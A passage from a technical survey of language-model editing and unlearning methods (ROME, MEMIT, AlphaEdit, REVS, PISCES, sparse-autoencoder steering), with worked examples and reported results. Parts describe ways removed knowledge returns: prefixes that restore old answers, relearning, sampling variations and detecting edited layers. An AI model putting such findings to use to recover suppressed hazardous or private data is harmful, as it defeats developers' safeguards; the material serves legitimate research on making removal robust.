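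The covariance $C$ reduces this leakage. Suppose the list $k = (0.6, 0.8)$ is common in ordinary text, so that $C = I + 9kk^\top$. Then $C^{-1}k_*$ is (0.676, −0.432), and the other fact receives 0.06/0.676, or about 9%, of the change. The second neuron's write vector now moves in the opposite direction to the first's, which cancels most of the effect when both neurons fire.

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Mark Oskin replaced $C^{-1}$ with the identity when editing a 12-layer model with GPT-2 small's architecture. The edit still brought the target token to rank five in the intended context, but it promoted the token 70 times as far everywhere else.

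With the covariance included, single edits stay fairly local. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from false statements about real subjects. They made 7,500 edits, each to a fresh copy of GPT-2 XL. After editing, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on essentially every edited prompt and on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, the correct answer was still more probable than the inserted one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer instead lowered that figure to 40.4%.

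The covariance controls which inputs trigger the change, but not how many later components respond to it. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) argues that this number, the fan-out, governs how far an edit spreads. In its baseline model, 691 later components read one unit associated with institutions and information. Training with a pressure against such sharing produced units that hardly any components read, but a developer editing an existing model can't choose how it was trained.

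### Many facts at once

Small leaks add up over many edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to insert thousands of facts together. If $K_1$ holds the new addresses and $R$ the changes in output that they require, the update to one layer is

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

Here $C_0$ is the covariance of ordinary activations multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly to protect existing facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME and MEMIT have the same two goals, but ROME requires the new fact to fit exactly while MEMIT only minimises the error. In the two-neuron example with $C_0 = I$, MEMIT would give the edited fact half of the intended change and the other fact 30% of it.

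MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It edits them from lowest to highest, each time dividing the change still needed equally among the layers left to edit. Because editing one layer alters the activations in the next, MEMIT recomputes the addresses before each edit.

MEMIT worked much better than repeated ROME edits. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J with MEMIT, the model gave the correct new answer on 96.7% of prompts, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before editing. With ROME, the figures were 21.0% and 0.9%, so the accumulated edits had destroyed most of what the model could recall.

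Part of MEMIT's advantage comes from solving for all the facts together. When *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time, the score on neighbouring facts fell steadily, as it did with ROME, although MEMIT overwrote only about a third as many of its earlier edits as ROME did.

### Editing in the null space

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restrict the update instead of balancing new facts against old ones. They collect activation lists for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and look for directions that these lists don't use, which make up the null space. If $K_0$ holds the lists and $P$ projects onto the null space, then

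$$(W + \Delta P)\,K_0 = WK_0,$$

so the edited layer returns the same outputs for all the sampled facts, however large the edit is. Further terms keep the update small and protect facts inserted in earlier rounds.

In the two-neuron example, suppose the sample contains only $(0.6, 0.8)$. Projecting that direction out of the address leaves $(0.64, -0.48)$, and scaling this so that the edited fact receives the full change gives $(1, -0.75)$. The sampled fact receives none of the change, but a third fact with activations $(0, 1)$, which the identity version left alone, receives −75% of it. The projection protects only the facts in the sample and those whose activations are linear combinations of theirs.

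The null space is also approximate in practice. With so many activation lists, a direction is rarely completely unused, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if its eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^\top$ is below 0.01.

They compared the methods after 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, applied in successive batches:

| Method | New answer preferred | Preferred on rephrased prompts | Similar subjects still correct |
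|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit is clearly better, but accuracy on similar subjects still fell by more than 20 points. This drop is consistent with the proof, because CounterFact's neighbouring facts may lie outside the sample, or partly in directions that the cut-off treats as free.

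Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the main results on all three original models. They continued to 10,000 edits and found that performance held through 3,000 edits but degraded after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's advantage carried over unevenly to newer models. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, 2,000 edits reduced accuracy on similar subjects from 85.1% to 60.0%.

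More worryingly for safety, making many edits worsened the models' refusal behaviour on the XSTest benchmark, even though the edits concerned ordinary facts. A developer who edits facts at this scale should therefore test both the facts and the model's refusals afterwards.

### Adding a condition on the read side

Another way to limit leakage is to specify when a correction applies. *HoReN* (2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, GRACE, which freezes all of the model's weights. GRACE keeps an external table whose entries each hold a stored activation vector from one layer, a replacement vector, and an acceptance radius. If the current activation is within an entry's radius of the stored vector, GRACE overwrites the activation with the replacement vector. Otherwise the model runs unchanged.

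Unlike ROME's update, this condition applies the whole change within the radius and none outside it. Suppose the stored vector is $(1, 0)$ and the radius is 0.5. The other fact, at $(0.6, 0.8)$, is 0.89 away, so it receives none of the change instead of the 60% it receives under ROME. But if a rephrased question about the edited fact produces $(0.7, 0.5)$, that vector is 0.58 away, so the model gives the old answer. A radius of 0.9 would cover the rephrased question but would also overwrite the other fact.

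WISE, another method that *HoReN* describes, combines a read-side condition with a write-side edit. It copies one MLP block and stores all the edits in the copy. A routing rule measures how strongly each token activates the difference between the copy and the original, and sends the token through the copy only if that activation exceeds a threshold.

In one experiment, which the paper calls rewiring, Oskin changed the condition that activates a neuron by replacing its read vector. Oskin kept the write vector exactly as trained, so that the neuron would produce its usual output after a different token. On a measure of how far that output moved to the new trigger, neurons in the GELU model scored 2.94, while those in a similar model with a sigmoid activation scored 0.002. A sigmoid never exceeds 1, so no read vector can make such a neuron write more than one copy of its write vector. Rewiring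 can also only redirect content that a neuron already writes.

In a second experiment, Oskin set both vectors of a rarely active neuron to make the model predict token B after token A. At the weakest strength that worked, B's rank after A rose from 578 to 1, and its rank elsewhere barely changed. Held-out loss rose by a quarter of one percent.

A stricter test covered many token pairs, depths and strengths. To pass, an edit had to bring B into the top ten after A without making B more likely anywhere else, and had to raise held-out loss by less than 10%. The basic edit passed in 25% of trials. Subtracting a threshold from the read vector, so that the neuron stayed off when A was only weakly present, raised the pass rate to 75%. Adjusting the write vectors of other neurons to cancel the leak raised it only to 32%.

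The threshold serves the same purpose as the bias of the neuron in the worked example, and the result suggests that deciding when an edit applies can matter more than cleaning up its output. But the model is small and each trigger is a single token. An edit to a fact about a named person has to work across many different wordings, which makes a good threshold harder to set.

### Where a fact appears and where an edit works

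ROME's choice of layer is based on the idea that a fact should be edited where the model stores it. Meng and colleagues supported this by showing that, on average, edits worked best in roughly the layers that causal tracing had identified. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this also holds for individual facts.

They took 652 CounterFact prompts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each prompt, they restored the MLP outputs around each of nine layers and measured the tracing effect, which is the share of the original probability that this recovered. They also edited the fact at each layer with ROME and measured the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the maximum possible rise.

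At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues obtained similar results with rephrased prompts, neighbouring facts, GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and a different localisation method, so the finding doesn't depend on that score alone.

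They also tried tasks that should depend more on where the original fact is stored, such as erasing or strengthening it. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. The highest figure came from a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to restore the correct answer despite noise in the subject's embeddings.

One proposed explanation is that information builds up in the residual stream over many layers, so a strong enough write at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing shows which vectors carry a fact in the unedited model, but not where a new write would change the answer.

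Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for a different behaviour in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* They studied Gemma 4 models that get stuck repeating an item when asked for long lists. For example, when asked for all 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, gave "Volans" for each of the last 41. The researchers set each layer's attention or MLP output to zero and measured how this changed the probability of the repeated token.

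In E2B, ablation had the strongest effect in layers 13 to 15, but the best edit was in layers 10 and 12. It multiplied one neuron's write vector by −0.8 and another's by 3. Lazaridis and colleagues reason that ablation shows where the model writes the repeated token, while preventing a loop requires a change before the repetition is determined.

The mismatch was less clear in the other three models, where the edited layers matched those selected by ablation on the original example. But when the researchers repeated the ablation on six looping examples per model, the top-ranked layer never matched the one originally selected. Developers can use ablation to find candidate layers, but they still need to test each edit on complete outputs.

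### Editing the lookup or the output

Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit takes effect. The choice of component does seem to matter for whether an edit lasts. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, compared two ways of choosing what to edit in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

Output-tracing methods, including causal tracing, rank components by how much they affect the final answer. Guo and colleagues suspected that this favours components that extract an answer late in the model and put it into the required format. Their alternative targets the MLP layers that look up facts about a subject and add them to the residual stream. Editing these layers is a read-side intervention on the heads that later extract the answer.

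The lookup layers for facts about athletes were found by training probes to predict each athlete's sport from the model's activations, then choosing the layers where accuracy rose fastest. For CounterFact, the search first identified the components that directly affected the answer, then the MLPs that acted through those components. Each method fine-tuned the same number of parameters, with extra loss terms to preserve other facts and general language ability.

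The main test was to change the sport a model associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes, then ask about it in multiple-choice form. Models with edited lookup layers chose the new sport more often than models edited by any other method, by more than 40 percentage points.

They also tried to recover the original facts by retraining each edited model on the correct sports for half of the athletes, then testing it on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the lost accuracy after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. Consistent with this, a probe could still identify the original sport almost perfectly in the early layers of models edited with output tracing.

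The relearning result comes only from this task. None of the methods allowed much relearning on CounterFact. For example, when the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player, relearning half of them unsurprisingly restored the rest. The edits also changed all the weight matrices in the chosen MLPs, so the experiment compares stages of recall and can't separate the effects of read and write weights within a layer.

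These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. An edit to almost any layer can override the answer on the prompt used for the edit, but a late-layer edit leaves the original information available to other components.

### When the old answer comes back

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all edit MLPs in the early or middle layers, but the edited model can still give the old answer. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial if it works on the plain prompt but fails when certain text comes first. For example, an edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct named the new US president when asked directly, but went back to Biden when the prompt began with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

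They tested three kinds of prefix: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question containing it. All three editing methods worked on every plain prompt, but the old answer often returned:

| Method | After Wikipedia summary | After repetition | After question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

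These figures overstate how often this would happen with a random fact, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases where a prefix had already brought the old answer back. The prefixes also contain or strongly suggest that answer, so the model may partly be copying it from the prompt instead of recalling it.

To find the cause, Xie and colleagues ran each prompt with and without the prefix and copied the residual stream from one run to the other. At the subject's last token, the prefix weakened the new answer in the earlier layers. The old answer overtook it only at the end of the prompt, in later layers, where some attention heads wrote the old answer into the stream. They traced this to particular directions in the heads' output matrices, and report a similar pattern in models trained to forget information.

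ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit leave these matrices unchanged, so even after a perfect edit to the MLPs, the right context could still restore the old answer through the attention heads. Editing the heads as well might prevent this, but the same heads may help recall many other facts.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

None of these experiments involved hazardous knowledge. Most of the facts have short answers, such as a city or a sport, whereas instructions for making a weapon combine many facts with a sequence of steps. Editing a fact with ROME also doesn't change its reverse. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. To remove a dangerous subject this way, a developer would have to list every relevant fact in both directions, which could easily require enough edits to damage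 the model and weaken its refusals.

The developer would also have to decide what to replace each fact with. ROME and its successors insert a new answer, and a false step in a dangerous procedure could create new risks. Lowering the probability of the right answer avoids this problem, but another prompt may still retrieve the information from the model.

Stored-key editors are even less suited to removal, because their frozen weights still contain the original knowledge and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the table. Someone who has the model can also detect weight edits. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one form of a ROME update can reveal which layer the developer edited.

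Guo and colleagues' results make the lookup layers the most promising target, since no later component can use information that never enters the residual stream. But retraining still recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy on athletes' sports, which may be too much when the knowledge is dangerous. Success on the original prompts is weak evidence of removal, so a developer should also ask rephrased and multiple-choice questions, add context that hints at the answer, and retrain the model on some of the removed facts to see whether the others return.

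## Suppressing memorised text

Language models can reproduce parts of their training data word for word, including contact details and copyrighted text. Factual editors such as ROME need a subject and a new answer, but a memorised passage has no obvious replacement. Researchers have therefore mostly looked for the neurons responsible for a passage and silenced them. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares this with leaving the neurons active and editing their output vectors.

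### Silencing the responsible neurons

*DEPN* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early method of this kind, finds "privacy neurons" and sets their activations to zero. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) trained image classifiers to confine memorisation to chosen neurons. On a standard set of small photographs, dropping those neurons cut accuracy from 99% to 3% on mislabelled training images, whose labels a network can only match by memorising them. Accuracy on correctly labelled images barely changed. However, a developer has to plan for this method before training.

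Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, searched trained language models for the neurons responsible for one memorised passage at a time. With their best search method, zeroing 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B lowered accuracy on the passage's tokens by 57.7 percentage points and accuracy on other memorised passages by 14.7 points. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons for one postal address also impaired recall of other addresses.

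Either the search was imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related passages. Chang and colleagues leave this open, but another of their tests makes the second explanation more plausible. They trained new text into 0.1% of a model's write vectors, then used each search method to select five times as many neurons. The best method found more than 80% of the neurons whose write vectors had been trained in three of four models.

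*Mitigating Privacy Seesaw in Large Language Models*, by Wu, Dong and colleagues, describes a "privacy seesaw", in which editing neurons to protect some private information can make the model more likely to reveal other private information. Shared neurons may also help explain this effect.

### Choosing neurons to rewrite

Hakimi and colleagues start with a prefix, the memorised text that follows it, and a target token in that text. In the simplest version, the target is the first token that isn't a common word, a punctuation mark or a single letter.

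They first select layers by projecting each MLP layer's output onto the vocabulary and dividing the target's score by the highest score of any token. A ratio of 1 means that the layer promotes the target above every other token. They keep up to five layers with a ratio above 0.2.

Within each layer, they measure how much the sum of the stream's absolute entries would fall without each neuron's contribution. They take the five neurons with the largest effect. This measure doesn't depend on the target token, so their last step is to keep only neurons whose write vectors have that token among their top or bottom 50. This leaves an average of 2.8 neurons per passage, with none for 49 of the 634 passages.

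A second version can edit at several positions in the passage. It ranks positions by how much an edit there should lower the target's score, relative to the size of the weight change, and makes up to five updates at the best ones.

### The least-squares update

The aim is to change the target's score by $\delta$ and leave every other token's score alone. In OLMo-7B, the main model in the study, the unembedding produces 50,304 scores but a write vector has only 4,096 entries, so in general no edit can do this exactly. Least squares finds the change that comes closest:

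$$\Delta w = \arg\min_{d} \sum_s \left(U_s\cdot d - \delta\,[s=t]\right)^2 = \delta\,(UU^\top)^{-1}U_t$$

Here $U$ is the unembedding matrix, $U_s$ is its column for token $s$, and $[s=t]$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token.

For example, suppose a two-dimensional stream has three tokens with unembedding vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the goal is to lower the first token's score by 3 without changing the others. Adding (−3, 0) to the write vector lowers the first score by 3, but it also lowers the third by 3. The least-squares change, (−2, 1), lowers the first score by only 2, raises the second by 1 and lowers the third by 1. This reduces the total squared error from 9 to 3.

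The first version of the paper (June 2026) sets the chosen token's score exactly, as (−3, 0) does. The October revision uses least squares, which spares similar tokens but achieves only part of the requested change.

### Why some tokens resist the edit

The part achieved is the realised fraction,

$$c_t = U_t^\top(UU^\top)^{-1}U_t,$$

which lies between 0 and 1. In the example it is 2/3 for every token. It is low when the target's unembedding vector is small or lies in directions that many other tokens use, because lowering the target would then disturb too many other scores.

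The fractions for all tokens add up to the number of dimensions in the stream, so they average about 0.08 in OLMo-7B. On their development passages, Hakimi and colleagues found that rarer tokens had much lower fractions (a rank correlation of −0.84).

The edit has a strength setting $\beta$. If a neuron contributes a positive amount to the target's score, the researchers request a new contribution of $-\beta$ times the old one. The requested change is therefore $-(1+\beta)$ times the old contribution, and only a fraction $c$ of it takes effect:

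$$\text{new contribution} = [1 - (1+\beta)\,c] \times \text{old contribution}$$

At the strength they used, 20, the multiplier is $1 - 21c$, which becomes negative when $c$ exceeds $1/21$, about 0.048. For a token with $c = 0.03$, the neuron keeps 37% of its contribution and still promotes the target. For a token with $c = 0.2$, the multiplier is −3.2, so the neuron suppresses the target 3.2 times as strongly as it used to promote it.

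The results for single-position edits follow the same pattern. The 585 edited passages divide as follows by their median realised fraction:

| Realised fraction | Passages | Still recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 28 | 100% |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 106 | 86.8% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 195 | 63.1% |
| 0.20 or more | 256 | 43.4% |

The groups also differ in their text and in which neurons the method selected, so the fraction may not account for the whole trend.

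### REVS

*REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) had already used a very similar edit. It projects a write vector onto the vocabulary, lowers the target token's score, and converts the scores back into a write vector with the pseudoinverse of the unembedding. Apart from the treatment of normalisation, this changes the write vector in the same direction as the least-squares update. But REVS keeps lowering the requested score until the token falls below a chosen rank, so it can still suppress the token when the realised fraction is small.

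REVS also aims to stop an attacker who reads the hidden layers from finding the target token there, so it edits every layer in which the token ranks high. To test this, Ashuach and colleagues projected each layer's stream onto the vocabulary and looked for the deleted tokens among the highest and lowest scores, and among the largest changes between layers. They also repeated the first search with random characters in the prompt. REVS resisted these attacks best overall in every comparison but one, where it came a close second.

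After editing with REVS, Llama-3-8B still completed 65.7% of the memorised email addresses that the edit was not meant to remove, but only 30.9% of the URLs. As in the ablation studies, removing some memorised strings damaged similar ones.

### Silencing compared with rewriting

The first version of Hakimi and colleagues' paper reported suppression rates of up to 87.9% on OLMo-7B, from a pool of 6,831 sequences. But the revision reported that the unedited model reproduced only 634 of these sequences when given the prefix alone. The original search had supplied the true text up to each position and checked only the next token, which is a much easier test. The first version also counted an edit as a success if it changed the model's output enough, even if the unedited output had not matched the training text.

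The revised results cover only the 634 passages. For each passage, the researchers generated one continuation by always taking the most probable token, five by beam search (which keeps several candidate texts in play), and 15 by random sampling. A passage counts as recoverable if any of these 21 continuations scores at least 0.75 on BLEU, which measures overlap in short token sequences and is 1 for an exact match. The researchers used 240 of the passages to develop the method, so this isn't a fully independent test.

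| Method | Average updates | Still recoverable | Same-token damage | Change on random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation, one position | 2.8 | 86.91% | 1.66% | 0.47 |
| Rewriting, one position | 2.8 | 63.56% | 7.11% | 0.27 |
| Zero ablation, several positions | 5.0 | 71.92% | 4.65% | 1.50 |
| Rewriting, several positions | 5.0 | 24.45% | 19.31% | 0.43 |
| Rewriting random neurons | 5.0 | 100% | 0.06% | 0.00 |
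| REVS | 376 | 32.02% | 4.06% | 0.08 |
| Steering | 0 | 28.39% | 7.80% | 68.18 |

Same-token damage is the share of previously correct predictions of the edited tokens, in other contexts, that become wrong after the edit. The last column shows the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the edit in randomly chosen contexts, in thousandths of a nat.

Rewriting the selected neurons was much more effective than ablating them, and rewriting random neurons had no effect. Both the choice of neurons and the new write vectors therefore matter. The comparison with ablation slightly favours rewriting, because the method chose positions that suit rewriting.

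Much of rewriting's advantage over zero ablation may come from pushing against the target rather than from preserving the rest of what a neuron writes. Zero ablation reduces the neuron's contribution to the target to 0, whereas rewriting usually makes it negative. When the realised fraction is between 0.05 and 0.10, the multiplier is between −0.05 and −1.1, so the edit ranges from roughly cancelling the contribution to reversing it at about its original size. In that group, 86.8% of passages remained recoverable, almost the same as under zero ablation at one position. One could test this explanation by multiplying the neurons' whole write vectors by a negative number, as Lazaridis and colleagues did with one of the neurons behind repetition loops.

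On random text, rewriting changed the model's predictions less than a third as much as zero ablation did at the same positions. Steering suppressed almost as many memorised passages as rewriting did, but it changed predictions on random text about 160 times as much. Steering was applied at one late layer on every input, and it subtracted half the average difference between the residual stream on memorised prefixes and on ordinary text.

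REVS made about 75 times as many updates as rewriting and left somewhat more passages recoverable. It needs most of those updates, because all 634 passages were still recoverable after the first five or the first twenty. But Hakimi and colleagues used settings published for a different model and edited one target token per passage, while REVS normally edits the two rarest tokens in a sensitive string. They also did not test whether the token remained visible in the hidden layers, which is what REVS is designed to prevent.

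The same update can promote a replacement token instead of suppressing the target. Promoting the end-of-text token left only 18.14% of passages recoverable, but mostly because it cut the output short, with 90% of the most probable continuations ending within 20 tokens. Promoting a redaction marker left 99.37% of passages recoverable.

### Damage to other uses of the same token

The main drawback of rewriting is that, as with the worked neuron, it also affects ordinary text where the same token is correct. After one edit, OLMo-7B could no longer complete the name of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, because the probability of "de" after "Mishcon" fell from 93% to effectively zero. Hakimi and colleagues chose this example for its severity, but across all passages, 19.31% of the tested predictions became wrong. Allowing 20 updates per passage left only 13 of the 634 passages recoverable, but raised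 the share of predictions that became wrong to 53.34%.

This test used contexts where the model had been especially confident, and confident predictions are harder to overturn. Damage to less certain predictions could be greater.

Targeting rare tokens reduces this damage but weakens the edit, because rare tokens tend to have low realised fractions. With a limit of five updates at one position, choosing the rarest token caused 0.86% damage but suppressed little, while choosing the most editable position caused 10.70% damage.

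Most of these effects would not show up on a standard benchmark. After five updates, accuracy on commonsense, science and factual questions changed by less than half a percentage point on average. To detect the effects, a developer has to test the model on other text that uses the edited tokens.

### Many passages and other models

These figures come from editing one passage at a time and restoring the weights after each edit. A developer with many passages to suppress would have to keep all the edits, so Hakimi and colleagues also applied 100 edits in a row, in three different orders. Rewriting with up to five updates per passage left 1% to 9% of the passages recoverable, compared with 25% to 27% for REVS.

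But it also degraded the model, and the extent depended heavily on the order. Perplexity rose from 16.59 to between 18.10 and 124.24, and accuracy on factual questions fell by between 1.5 and 24.5 points. With REVS, perplexity stayed below 20. REVS made far more updates, but its total change to the weights was about a quarter as large, so the number of updates doesn't reliably indicate how much an edit disturbs a model.

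The advantage over REVS in suppression did not carry over to the other three models:

| Model | Recoverable, rewriting | Recoverable, REVS | Same-token damage, rewriting | Same-token damage, REVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 24.45% | 32.02% | 19.31% | 4.06% |
| OLMo-1B | 90.24% | 36.10% | 3.68% | 9.18% |
| SmolLM-360M | 72.67% | 14.00% | 5.54% | 5.57% |
| Llama2-7B | 57.67% | 14.00% | 4.28% | 12.38% |

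REVS suppressed more memorised text than rewriting in all three models, but in Llama2-7B it also cut accuracy on factual questions by 8.8 points, while rewriting left accuracy almost unchanged. Hakimi and colleagues reused the OLMo-7B settings for rewriting, which may make it less effective in the smaller models. Their streams are narrower relative to their vocabularies, so the average realised fraction is about 0.04 in OLMo-1B and 0.02 in SmolLM-360M. Both fractions are too low for an edit of strength 20 to reverse a neuron's contribution. Llama2-7B has a higher average than OLMo-7B, however, so its weaker result must have another cause.

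### What a read edit might do

The study compares write edits with ablation and steering. None of these methods edits a neuron's read vectors, so the study doesn't show whether a read edit would do better or worse.

In principle, a read edit could cause less same-token damage by stopping a neuron from responding to the memorised prefix while leaving it active before the same token elsewhere. This would require a direction that distinguishes the memorised passage from other text. Avrahamy and colleagues found that a neuron's triggers are often separable, but they did not study memorised passages.

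The ablation results suggest a limit on how well this would work. If a read edit only stops a neuron from firing on the passage, it can't suppress the passage more than zero ablation, which left 71.92% of passages recoverable. To do better, the edit would have to make the activation negative, which is possible with OLMo-7B's gated neurons but not with ReLU neurons.

### Erasing a concept instead of a passage

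*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces another write-side method, PISCES, which aims to remove all of a model's knowledge of a concept, such as Harry Potter or uranium. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder trained on MLP outputs to split write vectors into features. It selects features whose vocabulary projections consist mostly of words for the concept, finds the write vectors where they are strongest, sets those features to negative values, and rebuilds the vectors. Like the rewriting method, PISCES pushes values past zero, but it targets a group of related words across many neurons instead of a single token.

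After PISCES erased 11 concepts from each of two models, accuracy on open-ended questions about those concepts fell to 14.3% of its original level in Gemma-2-2B and 7.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. On similar subjects, the models kept 84.1% and 87.6% of their accuracy. PISCES can erase only what the autoencoder has captured, and it worked less well for uranium, which had no clear features.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested whether their edits had removed the knowledge. They fine-tuned the edited models on text about each concept, excluding text that answered the test questions. Accuracy returned to 51.5% of its original level in Gemma and 65.4% in Llama. The models could not have learned these answers from the new text, so much of the knowledge must have survived the edit. Accuracy recovered more after most other methods, and in Llama it returned to at least 93% of its original level after all of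 them.

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* describes PISCES as a method for suppressing what a model generates about a concept. In tests on eight concepts, accuracy on open-ended questions was 6.5% in Gemma and 5.3% in Llama after PISCES, compared with 8.2% and 4.8% after RMU, a fine-tuning method.

### Suppression and removal

Hakimi and colleagues did not run a relearning test. Their recovery test starts from the original prefix and varies only how the model picks its next tokens. Changing this alone can recover the text after a weak edit. In one case, promoting the end-of-text token at a single position made the most probable continuation stop at once, but beam search still produced 20 tokens of *Paradise Lost* exactly. On a sample of 100 passages, raising the number of continuations from 21 to 76 increased the share recovered from 25% to 29% for rewriting with up to five updates, and from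 28% to 42% for REVS.

The location of the edits also suggests that the passage remains in the model. With up to five updates per passage, 91% of the rewritten neurons were in the last quarter of OLMo-7B's layers and 44% were in the final layer. Edits this late can't remove what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. A user might also get past a blocked token by typing it, since the edit doesn't target most of the tokens that follow. According to the first version of the paper, the method redirects what neurons contribute without removing the underlying representations.

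## Features that detect a concept and features that steer toward it

PISCES chooses autoencoder features by the words they promote. When steering a model, researchers more often choose features by the text that activates them, because that text is easy to collect and read. But a feature can reliably detect a concept and still do little to make the model write about it.

### How a sparse autoencoder reads and writes

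A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder measures how strongly each feature is present in a vector $x$ from the residual stream, and the decoder rebuilds $x$ from those measurements:

$$z_i = \sigma(e_i\cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = \sum_i z_i\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder vector $e_i$ acts as feature $i$'s read vector, and the decoder vector $d_i$ as its write vector. The function $\sigma$ sets weak responses to zero. Training reduces the difference between $x$ and $\hat x$ while penalising the number of active features.

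Unlike a neuron, the autoencoder is not part of the model. Its decoder vector describes something already in the stream, and it affects the model only when researchers put an edited reconstruction back. To steer with feature $i$, they set $z_i$ to a chosen value $\alpha$. If they also restore the part of $x$ that the autoencoder failed to rebuild, as Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) do in *Steering LLMs?*, the new stream is

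$$x + (\alpha - z_i)\,d_i.$$

A feature's decoder vector sets the direction it adds, and its encoder affects only how much it adds. Examples that activate the feature are evidence about the encoder, but the effect of steering depends on the decoder vector and on how later layers respond to it.

### Why a good detector can point the wrong way

Jørgensen and Hansen treat the decoder vectors as the features' representations. They cite a 2014 neuroimaging paper in which Haufe and colleagues showed that the weights of a good detector may not indicate where the signal is.

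Suppose one coordinate of the stream contains a signal $s$ plus noise $n$, and another contains only the noise, so that $x = (s+n,\; n)$. The "noise" could be another concept that the model uses. If $s$ and $n$ are independent, with variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$, the covariance matrix of $x$ and the covariance of $x$ with the signal are

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}\sigma_s^2+\sigma_n^2 & \sigma_n^2\\ \sigma_n^2 & \sigma_n^2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad c = \begin{pmatrix}\sigma_s^2\\ 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

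The linear detector with the smallest squared error is

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}c = \frac{1}{\sigma_s^2\sigma_n^2}\begin{pmatrix}\sigma_n^2 & -\sigma_n^2\\ -\sigma_n^2 & \sigma_s^2+\sigma_n^2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\sigma_s^2\\ 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

It recovers the signal exactly, since $(s+n)-n = s$. The second coordinate contains no signal, but the detector needs it to cancel the noise.

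The signal's pattern is the change in $x$ when $s$ rises by 1, which is $c/\sigma_s^2 = (1, 0)$. Multiplying the detector $w$ by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ gives $c$, which points in the same direction. The average of $x$ when the signal is present minus its average when the signal is absent is also $(1, 0)$.

An autoencoder feature can use both vectors, with $(1,-1)$ as its encoder vector and $(1,0)$ as its decoder vector. A second feature, for the noise, could have the encoder vector $(0,1)$ and the decoder vector $(1,1)$. Together the two features reconstruct the stream exactly, because $s(1,0) + n(1,1) = (s+n, n)$.

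Steering along the detector by adding $(1,-1)$ has the same effect as raising the signal by 2 and lowering the noise by 1. If the noise normally stays between −0.1 and 0.1, this pushes the second coordinate far outside its usual range.

Removing the detector direction is also misleading. Let $s = 4$ and $n = 1$, so that $x = (5, 1)$. Projecting out $(1,-1)$ leaves $(3, 3)$. The detector now gives 0, but a later component that reads the first coordinate still receives half of the signal, and one that reads the second coordinate now receives signal it did not receive before. Setting the autoencoder feature to zero subtracts $4 \times (1,0)$. This leaves $(1,1)$, which is what the stream would contain without the signal.

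Using the decoder vector avoids this problem but does not guarantee an effect, because neither the detector nor the pattern reflects what later layers read. For example, if the next word depends only on the second coordinate, adding $(1,0)$ does not change it.

### Input and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) developed separate scores for what a feature detects and what it promotes. For each feature, they projected the decoder vector onto the vocabulary and kept the top 20 tokens.

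The input score is based on 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature. Each sentence contributes the token where activation peaks, and the score is the share of those tokens that also appear among the feature's top 20 tokens.

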